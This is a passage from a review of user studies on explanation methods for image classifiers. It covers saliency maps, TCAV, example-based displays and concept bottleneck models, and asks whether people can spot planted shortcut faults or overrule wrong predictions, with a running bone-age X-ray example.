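The false alarms are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps of tagged X-rays with the ideal map $G$, and the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. These models don't use the tag, yet their maps highlight it almost as much as the faulty models' maps do. On photographs of dogs, the normal models' input-gradient maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the faulty models' did (0.71). A radiologist who sees a bright tag on a saliency map has a reason to test the model by pasting tags onto other X-rays, but she can't yet conclude that the model uses the tag.

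Guided backpropagation scores highest at detecting the tag but also has the most false alarms, and an earlier experiment suggests why. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, and its guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same. A map that hardly depends on what the upper layers have learned will probably highlight any sharp-edged object, including a tag the model ignores.

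The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this, since a high score shows that a method fails. The other three methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which by the researchers' own rule of thumb means that the two models' maps look rather different. But a radiologist has only one model, and no normal model to compare it with. Gradient maps are also speckled, and the maps of two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. So the low scores don't show that anybody would notice the fault.

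### Concepts and training images

When Adebayo and colleagues included the tag or the stripes among the concepts for TCAV, they could see from the scores that the faulty models relied on them. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. With only the clinical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish a faulty model's scores from a normal one's, whichever shortcut they had planted. A radiologist who tests every concept in her textbook would therefore find nothing wrong with a model that relies on hospital tags. TCAV did better than the saliency maps on false alarms, since it did not rate the shortcuts as important in normal models.

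Instead of choosing the concepts themselves, people could try having software propose them. The ACE method cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether its segmentation step would isolate the planted shortcuts. The step separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25 per cent of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

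For influence functions, the measure was the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the image under study. This share was higher in the faulty models, because every tagged training image was also a pre-puberty image. Developers often take a high share as a good sign, since a model that has learned the right features should rely on pre-puberty hands to recognise a pre-puberty hand. Someone who watched only this number would therefore trust the faulty model more. Looking at the training images themselves is more informative, because for a tagged X-ray, a larger share of the top-ranked training images also have tags. But this only helps if the person has picked a tagged X-ray.

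The radiologist's chance of opening a tagged X-ray by accident depends on how common tags are. Suppose 2 per cent of a hospital's X-rays have one. If she opens 20 at random, the chance that at least one has a tag is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 per cent. She would have to open 149 for a 95 per cent chance. Opening only X-rays that the model has classified as pre-puberty would improve her odds, because a faulty model gives nearly all tagged X-rays that classification. The map she sees by default, which is for the predicted class, would then also be the right one.

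### How 200 people rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that sort dogs by breed. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. Some knew about possible shortcuts and others did not, and people in both groups saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The table shows their median ratings on the five-point scale, where 5 means they would definitely recommend the model for use.

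| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among uninformed participants, all three explanations lowered the median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, and the researchers report all three results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical tester was undecided, which would not be enough reason to withdraw a model from a hospital. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they made people more cautious without helping them distinguish faulty models from the normal one.

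Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led participants to reject a faulty model, and only when they knew what to look for. Participants who had both TCAV scores and that knowledge were the only group to give faulty models a median rating below the midpoint. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies on saliency maps, summarises this result by saying that concepts were more helpful.

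The ratings support a weaker claim, that TCAV made informed people stricter without helping them tell faulty models from normal ones any better than SmoothGrad's saliency maps did. Informed people who saw TCAV scores rated the faulty model lower than SmoothGrad users did, but they also rated the normal model lower, at 3 instead of 4. The gap between the two models was one point with either method, the same as in the uninformed groups. Informed people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point *higher* than the normal one, so a one-point gap in either direction is weak evidence.

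One person's answer can also move the median on a five-point scale by a full point. If 13 people in a group of 25 answer 2 and the other 12 answer 3, the median is 2, but it becomes 3 if one person switches from 2 to 3. A rating of 2 also does not identify a fault. This experiment comes closer than any other evidence on noticing faults to a direct comparison of the three kinds of explanation. It slightly favours concepts for checking a known, visible fault, but gives no reason to prefer any of the three for finding an unknown one.

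### Other tests of saliency maps

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on a fault that was easier to reveal. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated the model on the same five-point scale. One faulty model used the background as a shortcut, and the background takes up much more of a picture than a tag does. With the input gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for this model and 4 for the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

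Two of the methods produced a gap of two points, a better result than any in the later study, although some participants still recommended the faulty model. Most of those who judged that model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. People hardly used the maps to judge the other faults in the earlier study. For example, participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can see the mistake when a model labels a beagle as a pug, but a correct prediction doesn't reveal that the model used a shortcut. Since every participant saw a map, the study can't show how they would have rated the shortcut model from its predictions alone.

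The original TCAV paper reports a less encouraging test. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions written across the bottom. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often or always a random word. They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed 50 online workers pictures with saliency maps, four at a time, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

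People using the maps chose the right answer 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no clear difference in importance or judged it the wrong way round. Whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so an engineer could not have solved the problem by settling on one of them.

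Kim and colleagues gave the 50 workers only saliency maps, so the 52 per cent is evidence against saliency maps but not evidence for concepts. Some later accounts nevertheless claim that concepts helped people more than maps did. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that people who received TCAV scores could almost always tell which model they were looking at. They cite the original paper, which reports no such test. Kim and colleagues did compute TCAV scores for the same networks, and the scores closely matched what each network relied on. It's quite plausible that people could have read the answer off a TCAV chart, because its bars would have been labelled "caption" and "cab", but that remains a guess.

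Saliency maps might do badly only because the methods that compute them are poor. To check this, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, used hand-written rules to draw ideal maps. Participants with some machine learning experience compared two detectors of buses and trains. The researchers had trained one of them on images of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses or trains. After studying 32 examples, participants judged which detector was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. The ideal maps followed a pattern that revealed the answer.

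People who saw the ideal maps throughout were right 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for people who saw no maps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is far too small to prove that even a perfect saliency map is useless, though people often quote this sort of result as proof. It spread 43 participants over seven conditions, about six in each, and Im and colleagues say they could not have detected a small improvement. A gain of eight points would be worth having if it is real.

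In written answers about how the detectors differed, 5 of 12 people with ideal maps (41.7 per cent) mentioned that one detector responded to cars, compared with 1 of 6 people without maps (16.7 per cent) and 3 of 24 with ordinary SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps (12.5 per cent). Naming the fault matters more for a correction than choosing the right detector image by image, so the ideal maps may have helped with the more important task.

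A second task suggests that showing people maps at all can make them less likely to notice a simple pattern. Participants had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a detector's answer. The simplest rule was that blurring never changed an answer of "no bus or train". Five of the six people without maps described this rule, but only 3 of the 24 with ordinary maps did. Some of the others came up with elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. People who had a map for every image mostly tried to interpret the maps one at a time, while those who had maps only during training were more likely to compare similar examples. A radiologist who studies heatmaps one at a time might miss a pattern that she would have seen by comparing the X-rays side by side.

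### Grids, counterfactuals and discovered concepts

Sixt and colleagues showed one group of participants that kind of side-by-side view, a sorted grid of animal pictures. They compared it with counterfactual images and with concepts that software had discovered. Participants had to say which of five attributes the model used.

They made the counterfactual images with an invertible network, one that can turn its internal features back into a picture. The network converts a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score as $w^\top z + b$. To raise the score, the researchers moved the features in the direction of the weights $w$ and converted the result back:

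$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The score rises by exactly $\alpha w^\top w$, so the researchers could choose how much to change it. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually from one class to the other.

To get the concepts, the researchers decomposed the network's activations into ten components and kept the five that correlated best with the score. Even these correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34. Participants saw each component as a row of five pictures with regions highlighted and no name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses passed the quality checks.

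| Attribute | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The small overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant, but each helped participants identify different attributes. Every participant with counterfactuals identified the leg position, and many more found the colour bias than with the grid, although the researchers had made it hard to see. The grid showed both kinds of animal in both colours, and many people assumed that colour could matter only if all the animals of one kind had the same colour. A counterfactual shows one animal's colour shifting as its score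 changes, which makes a tendency easier to see. Sixt and colleagues did not preregister the tests for single attributes, so these differences are less certain than the overall result.

The counterfactuals did worse on the background because they also changed it slightly. The researchers trained a second network to measure the attributes, and it measured an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.440 for colour and 0.662 for leg position. Of the 21 people who wrote that they had noticed the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. On an X-ray, a counterfactual that erased the tag but also softened the edge of a bone might lead a radiologist to think the classifier relied on the bone.

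People shown the discovered concepts did worse than the 50 per cent they would have scored by guessing. About four in five thought that the background mattered, and two thirds thought that colour did not. The highlighted regions were ambiguous in the same way as the heatmap of the red sports car, because an animal's colour and shape are in the same place. Sixt and colleagues had predicted this problem and registered the prediction. The display misled people in a consistent direction, though the researchers had not designed it badly on purpose. One participant pointed out that the highlights always covered at least the whole animal, and would have expected them to cover only the legs and spine if leg position mattered. In all, 38 people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time.

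### Irrelevant features that people see but do not mind

People may also notice that a model uses an irrelevant feature and fail to object. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this with pictures of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI classified each picture as dangerous or not, and 59 participants saw five other pictures that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature with the classified picture, the AI was using that feature, and if the feature varied among them, the AI was ignoring it.

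Three of the features were relevant to danger: how far the person was from the tracks, which way they were facing, and what they were doing. The fourth, the background, was irrelevant. Participants first watched a video that explained the method and warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI would work well on other images. They then rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

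| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rewarded the AI for using relevant features but did not penalise it for using the background. Of the 59 participants, only 5 gave clearly higher ratings when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same and 40 made little distinction. When the AI got the distance wrong, participants on the whole preferred a constant background, so they were giving the AI credit for using a shortcut.

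Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have asked only whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger, which is an easier question than what the AI was using. A radiologist could make the same mistake with a row of tagged X-rays by checking that the growth plates look similar and ignoring the corner of the film. The effect may be weaker with a real tag, since she would have nothing else to look at if the images were cropped tightly around it. The study also used novices and a rating that did not ask directly about faults. Still, the participants had been warned, and the repeated background was much easier to spot than most real shortcuts would be.

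### Who names the fault

The word "concept" covers two different kinds of display, and their results seem contradictory. TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty model in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, while the concepts of Sixt and colleagues did far worse than a plain grid of pictures. A TCAV score comes with a name, so a person who knows that a hospital tag is irrelevant can object to the model using it without interpreting anything. The discovered concepts and the railway pictures have no names, so the person has to look at several images, find what they have in common and decide whether the model should be using it. By the definition used here, they are closer to example-based explanations than to concept explanations.

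The two experiments also gave people different amounts of help in thinking of the fault. People shown TCAV clearly rejected the model only if they knew about possible shortcuts. Sixt and colleagues named the attributes for everyone, but the discovered concepts still failed because people could not match the highlighted regions to the listed attributes. The comparison groups also differed, as Adebayo and colleagues did not compare TCAV with a sorted grid.

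These differences narrow the advantage of named concepts over saliency maps. Named concepts are good for confirming or rejecting a suspicion that someone already has about a visible feature. When nobody has a suspicion, a display of many images has an advantage over TCAV because it can include a shortcut that nobody thought to list. For example, if a model relied on hospital tags, a grid of X-rays sorted by predicted class would have most of the tagged ones in the same column. This is an inference from Sixt and colleagues' result, since they did not test a fault as unexpected as a hospital tag.

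### Practitioners looking for faults

People may be able to name the features behind a fault that no analyst has thought of beforehand. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, used a method called SECA, in which crowd workers look at saliency maps and describe what the highlighted regions contain. Software then counts how often each word appears with each prediction. A worker who sees a bright patch over a cactus writes "cactus", whether or not anybody suspects that the model uses cacti.

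They put these named concepts into an interface together with saliency maps, the images themselves and a table of the model's errors. Eighteen machine-learning practitioners each spent an hour using it to look for faults in a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, all the training images of the Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. Some faults caused errors on the test images, while others, like the water, led to correct predictions.

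Two thirds of the practitioners found faults, and the average was 3.5 faults with a suitable correction for each. This task was more realistic than rating a model from 1 to 5, because participants had to describe each fault and propose a correction. But after letting them explore freely, the researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant, so the average partly reflects prompting. It also excludes three very experienced participants who found fewer than two faults because they did not want to look for them in the features the model used. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows more about how people search for faults than about how much the explanations helped.

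Most participants started from the model's errors. They opened a cell in the error table, such as goldfinches classified as grosbeaks, and compared its images and maps with those of correct predictions. None of them thought to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them or they came across one by accident. A radiologist who searched this way would skip the tagged pre-puberty X-rays.

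When participants did find such faults, saliency maps and concept lists helped in different ways. While comparing saliency maps to understand an error, some people noticed that the maps of correctly classified birds highlighted something odd. Others scanned the list of named concepts for the whole dataset and noticed "water" or "branch", which a bird classifier would not seem to need. The list helped people quickly spot frequent faults, but it could not explain a rare one. In one case, the model had mistaken a goldfinch for a grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made part of it look red. The list had no entry for brightness, so only the picture and its saliency map could reveal the cause.

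People also drew wrong conclusions from each kind of explanation. Some assumed that any feature a map highlighted on a correctly classified bird was a good one, so they blamed the features on misclassified birds instead. One participant decided from a few pictures that the model was biased towards colour, then looked at more pictures with that in mind and accepted the idea without checking which colours or species were involved. People who used the named concepts sometimes based a theory on a feature that appeared in very few images. Several participants checked an idea from one kind of explanation against another, for instance by looking for a listed feature in the maps of individual birds. Balayn and colleagues regard the kinds as complementary for this reason. Their observations support that view, but they did not test whether people with two kinds find more faults than people with one.

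All but one participant preferred pictures to text, and the most experienced had the strongest preference for saliency maps, which they already knew. Participants with little experience of image classifiers found fewer faults, and some did not know where to start. A hospital that gives its radiologists such an interface would probably also need to give them a procedure that starts with looking at correct predictions.

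### From finding a fault to an updated model

All of these experiments stop once people have rated a model, chosen one or described a fault. No published experiment appears to give different groups saliency maps, concepts or examples for the same fault, update the model with each group's feedback, and compare the resulting models. Without one, we have to combine evidence that an explanation helps people find faults with separate evidence about the later steps, where its advantage may disappear.

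A user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes fairly close to testing this, though it leaves out saliency maps, one of the three kinds of explanation. Participants help to improve a prototype network called PIP-Net by looking at the ten image patches that best match each prototype and marking the prototypes that focus on the wrong object. They also help to improve a concept bottleneck model by marking the named concepts that seem irrelevant. However, the instructions begin by explaining shortcuts with the example of wolves in snow, and the researchers themselves added some potentially spurious concepts to the bottleneck's list. Participants therefore have to recognise a bad feature when they see its name, which is much easier than suspecting a hospital tag that nobody has mentioned.

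## Overruling a wrong prediction on a single image

A radiologist with one X-ray in front of her does not need to know everything the classifier relies on. She has to decide whether to accept its answer for this child. An explanation can help by confirming right answers or by exposing wrong ones, and it may do one at the expense of the other. Over many X-rays, the share of her decisions that are right is

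$$A = (1 - e)\,a + e\,r$$

Here $e$ is the share of the model's predictions that are wrong, $a$ is the share of right predictions that she accepts, and $r$ is the share of wrong predictions that she overrules. Suppose the bone-age classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of X-rays, and she accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and overrules 40 per cent of its wrong ones. She is then right 89.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 90 per cent she would get by accepting every answer. If an explanation raises $r$ to 60 per cent but lowers $a$ to 90 per cent, she catches more mistakes, but her accuracy falls to 87 per cent. The explanation may still be worth using if a missed mistake does more harm than a needless second look.

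Experimenters usually show people a much higher proportion of wrong predictions than a working classifier would make, so catching mistakes affects their average results more than it would in a hospital. Most experimenters also ask only whether the prediction is right, while a radiologist who rejects a prediction still has to supply the correct class.

### Saliency maps and similar images

Overruling a wrong prediction depends on anticipating when a model will fail. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested that skill. Its 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in photographs. Each photograph came with 12 similar training images and the network's result for each one: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants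 also saw saliency maps for these 12 images, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Across all groups, people did well when the network had correctly detected the animal (79.4 per cent). They did worse than guessing on the mistakes that somebody would need to overrule, both false alarms (46.9 per cent) and missed animals (36.7 per cent). They expected the network to be right on 67 per cent of the photographs, but it was right on only 43 per cent. Everyone saw the same 14 photographs, so the figures for each type of outcome are based on four to six images.

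The maps did change what people noticed. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84 per cent of those mentioned by people with maps, compared with 55 per cent for people without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this may draw attention away from features a map cannot highlight, such as contrast or lighting. They also found the maps of missed animals almost useless, because a map highlights evidence for a class and there was hardly any to highlight.

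Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject a classifier's predictions. Every participant saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score. A fourth saw a placebo map of the most eye-catching object, and a fifth saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the network's internal representation. One set of photographs covered 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and the other covered 120 dog breeds. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with about 30 people in each cell.

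| What people saw | 1,000 classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Placebo map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

With the 1,000 classes, similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the placebo, and neither real saliency method differed significantly from the placebo. With the dogs, similar images and Extremal Perturbation were significantly worse than no explanation. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third almost invisibly to make it fail. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on the dogs.

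The two sets of photographs differ in how much the classes resemble one another. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The most similar lorikeets in the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. When the classifier confused two breeds of dog, the most similar images of the wrong breed looked almost identical to the dog, and people took the resemblance as confirmation. On unaltered dog photographs, people rejected 41.7 per cent of the wrong labels when shown no explanation but only 33.0 per cent when shown similar images. Hands at neighbouring stages of growth probably look alike in the way dog breeds do, so showing a radiologist similar X-rays from only the predicted class calls for caution.

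The heatmaps often highlighted the whole animal or object whether or not the label was right. Many developers score heatmaps by how precisely they locate the object, but this score hardly predicted whether people would decide correctly, with a correlation of at most 0.22.

The poor result for similar dogs also depends on how many labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how people would do on the ordinary mix of unaltered photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly and confidently. People who saw similar dogs would have done best, with 82.9 per cent of their decisions correct. They readily accepted the classifier's labels, which hurt them in the experiment but helps when most labels are right. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence threshold would have been right 81.1 per cent of the time, and the other groups of people would have done worse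 than the program.

The researchers repeated the test on the 1,000 classes with 11 experts in machine learning. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. This agrees with the result for lay people but adds little evidence, because the standard error of the difference is about four points, judging by the spread of the scores.

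### Showing evidence against the prediction

Similar images from the predicted class mostly show people why the label could be right. The same research group later tried two displays that make it easier to see why the label could be wrong.

The first display marks which parts of the images match. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes classifiers that start with the 50 training images most similar to the photograph. They cut each image into 49 patches, re-rank the 50 images by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. People see five training images with boxes around the patches that matched. Boxes that link a bird's wing to a piece of sky are a reason to doubt the prediction. The researchers tested two versions, which pair the patches differently,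 on about 60 people per display for each set of photographs. Half of the predictions were wrong. The table shows the percentage of right decisions.

| What people saw | 1,000 classes | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| Similar whole images | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| Matching patches, version 1 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| The same images without boxes | 77.7 | 64.1 |
| Matching patches, version 2 | 77.2 | 69.7 |
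| The same images without boxes | 77.6 | 65.7 |

The comparison with no explanation is weak because people in that group judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs. Hiding the boxes is a much better controlled test, since the predictions and training images stayed the same. On the birds, the boxes alone added about four points in each version. With the 1,000 classes, which were mostly familiar, the boxes made no significant difference.

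*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays for people checking a classifier's bird labels. One group of 33 people saw five similar birds of the predicted species. They made the right decision 54.6 per cent of the time and rejected only 22.3 per cent of the wrong labels. Another group of 27 saw one bird from each of the classifier's five most probable species. They were right 64.6 per cent of the time and rejected 49.3 per cent of the wrong labels, but they accepted 79.8 per cent of the right labels, compared with 91.0 per cent in the first group.

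Half of the labels in this experiment were wrong, but the classifier was wrong on only 11.4 per cent of all the test photographs. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, their accuracy according to the formula would be about 83 per cent with one species shown and 76 per cent with five. Accepting every label would give 88.6 per cent. The five-species display is more accurate only when more than 29 per cent of the labels are wrong. This calculation is rough, because people might become less suspicious if they saw fewer mistakes, but a gain of ten points in the experiment could easily become a loss in ordinary use.

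A hospital could avoid some of this loss by asking people only about the images on which the classifier is unsure, where it is wrong more often. In a 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this. With the 1,000 classes, average accuracy across four classifiers rose from 85.8 per cent for the classifiers alone to 87.9 per cent. On the birds it stayed at 86.8 per cent, because lay people were not good enough at judging the difficult birds to improve it. A radiologist should be better able to improve accuracy on hand X-rays.

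The five-class display looks promising for the toddler's tagged X-ray. The most similar pre-puberty X-rays would probably have tags too, and might seem to confirm the prediction. But an untagged infant's hand next to them would show growth plates much more like the toddler's. Nobody has tested this on predictions caused by a shortcut, though.

### Letting people choose where the model looks

The displays so far are fixed, so a person who distrusts one can only reject the classifier's answer. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, let people change which regions a bird classifier compared. They used the second version of the patch-matching classifier from 2022. Participants could select patches in a seven-by-seven grid, and the classifier then compared only those patches and showed a new prediction with new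 matches. In one example, the classifier compared only the bird's body and predicted a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, it correctly predicted a cardinal.

Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions on whether the original prediction was right. They were correct 72.7 per cent of the time with the fixed display and 73.6 per cent when they could choose the patches, not a significant difference. Choosing the patches didn't help them catch mistakes either. They rejected 60.1 per cent of the wrong predictions with the fixed display and 59.4 per cent with the adjustable one.

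People tried about two selections per bird on average, and whether the prediction changed influenced their decisions. They accepted a correct prediction 90.8 per cent of the time when it stayed the same, but only 75.2 per cent when it changed. They rejected a wrong prediction 52.6 per cent of the time when it stayed the same, and 65.4 per cent when it changed to the right species. People seem to have treated stability as a sign that the classifier was right. This is sensible when the classifier errs because it used the wrong part of the image, but it fails when the classifier makes the same mistake whichever part it uses.

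Nguyen and colleagues suggest that identifying birds may have been a poor choice of task, since most of the birds were large and centred and the classifier already relied on them. Classifying hand X-rays that have a tag in the corner is a better candidate. If a radiologist selected only the patches with bones and the classifier's answer changed from pre-puberty to infancy, she would have a strong reason to overrule the original answer and a good clue about what caused it.

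### One intervention, worked through

In a concept bottleneck model, a person changes a named value instead of a region. The model that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built to distinguish two kinds of sparrow is small enough to follow by hand. It gives each of six concepts a value $c_j$ between −1 (absent) and +1 (present), multiplies each value by a weight $w_j$, and turns the total into a probability:

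$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j c_j, \qquad P(\text{Savannah sparrow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The model predicts a Savannah sparrow if the probability is at least 0.5 and a Le Conte's sparrow otherwise. The concepts in the table are the real ones, but the weights and values are invented. The example is a photograph of a Savannah sparrow whose striped chest the model has failed to detect.

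| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.36 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.3 | +0.5 | −0.65 |
| Plain sides | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
| Crested head | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| White throat | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.56 |
| Striped chest | +1.5 | −0.6 | −0.90 |

The contributions add up to −0.65, which gives a probability of 34 per cent, so the model wrongly predicts a Le Conte's sparrow. The user sees the stripes and clicks on "striped chest", which sets its value to +1. Changing one value changes the total by

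$$\Delta s = w_j\,(\tilde{c}_j - c_j) = 1.5 \times (1 - (-0.6)) = 2.4$$

where $\tilde{c}_j$ is the new value. The total is now 1.75, the probability of a Savannah sparrow is 85 per cent, and the prediction is right.

Not every correct edit has this effect. Suppose the bird also has a crest and the user corrects only that. The total rises by 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 to −0.13, the probability is 47 per cent, and the model still predicts a Le Conte's sparrow. A correct edit can even make a right prediction wrong if two errors had cancelled each other out. In another photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the model might again miss the stripes but also detect a crest that isn't there, with a value of +0.8, and reach a total of +0.3. If the user removes the crest but overlooks the stripes, the total falls by 0.72 to −0.42, and the label becomes wrong even though the list of concepts is more accurate.

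### Simulated users and real ones

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, they tested interventions with a simulated user that replaced wrong concept values with the annotated ones. These replacements made the models' labels more accurate. Many later papers have used the same test, which shows how much a model could gain from perfect corrections.

Bogani and colleagues tested the sparrow model with a final sample of 342 people, about 85 in each of four groups. Each participant classified ten photographs, two of which the model had misclassified. One group worked unaided, a second saw the model's label, and a third saw the label and the six concepts. The fourth group could also edit the concepts and watch the label change. Participants were not told whether their answers were right. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and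 checked the annotations by hand, so conditions were favourable for editing.

The figures marked "about" in the table are not in the paper. They are calculated from its other averages and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

| What people saw | All photographs (%) | Model right (%) | Model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
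| Label and concepts | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 89 | 60 |
| The same, without people who never edited | 86 | 91 | 65 |

Only the two groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group. However, the three groups that had the model's help did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't show that concepts made the difference. A person who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80 per cent, about three points below the group with editable concepts.

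The improvement over unaided work also came from the photographs the model classified correctly, where all three groups with the model did significantly better. On the photographs it got wrong, none of the differences was significant, and the averages suggest that people did worse with the model's label than without it. The concepts helped people accept correct predictions more than they helped them overrule wrong ones. The evidence on wrong predictions is thin, though, because the experiment used only four misclassified photographs.

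Of the 86 people who could edit the concepts, 30 (35 per cent) never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86 per cent, which is significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But this comparison is no longer fair, because it removes the least active people from one group but not from the others. People who edit concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully.

The published figures weakly suggest that this happened. The whole group averaged 83 per cent and the 56 editors averaged 86, so the other 30 averaged about 77. Those 30 had used the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which averaged 82 per cent, so they were probably less careful or less interested to begin with, although rounding and the small number of people leave some doubt.

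Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In a second experiment, in which people sorted real emails from fraudulent ones, removing those who never edited did not raise accuracy. This gives their view some support, but extra care may matter less with emails, which people already know how to judge, than with unfamiliar sparrows. The researchers also found that people were right on 88 per cent of the photographs where they made an edit and 79 per cent of those where they didn't. But people chose when to edit, and may have done so when a mistake was obvious. An experiment could settle this by requiring everyone in one group to review each concept before answering.

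Exclusions also affected the comparison with unaided people. The researchers excluded 38 per cent of participants in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were therefore unusually attentive. If attentive people classify birds better, the true benefit of the model is larger than the table shows.

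Real editing was also much less thorough than simulated editing. People changed 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the right ones. If one of the six values is wrong, a participant corrects 0.33 values on average and spoils 0.25 (five right values at 5 per cent each), which cancels most of the benefit. Some changes to right values were probably experiments that people undid with a second click, so the real balance is somewhat better. The balance also improves as the model gets more concepts wrong, because there are more values to correct and fewer to spoil.

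### When better concepts do not give a better label

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, separately measured how people's edits affected the concepts and the label. They ran one study with experts and one with lay people.

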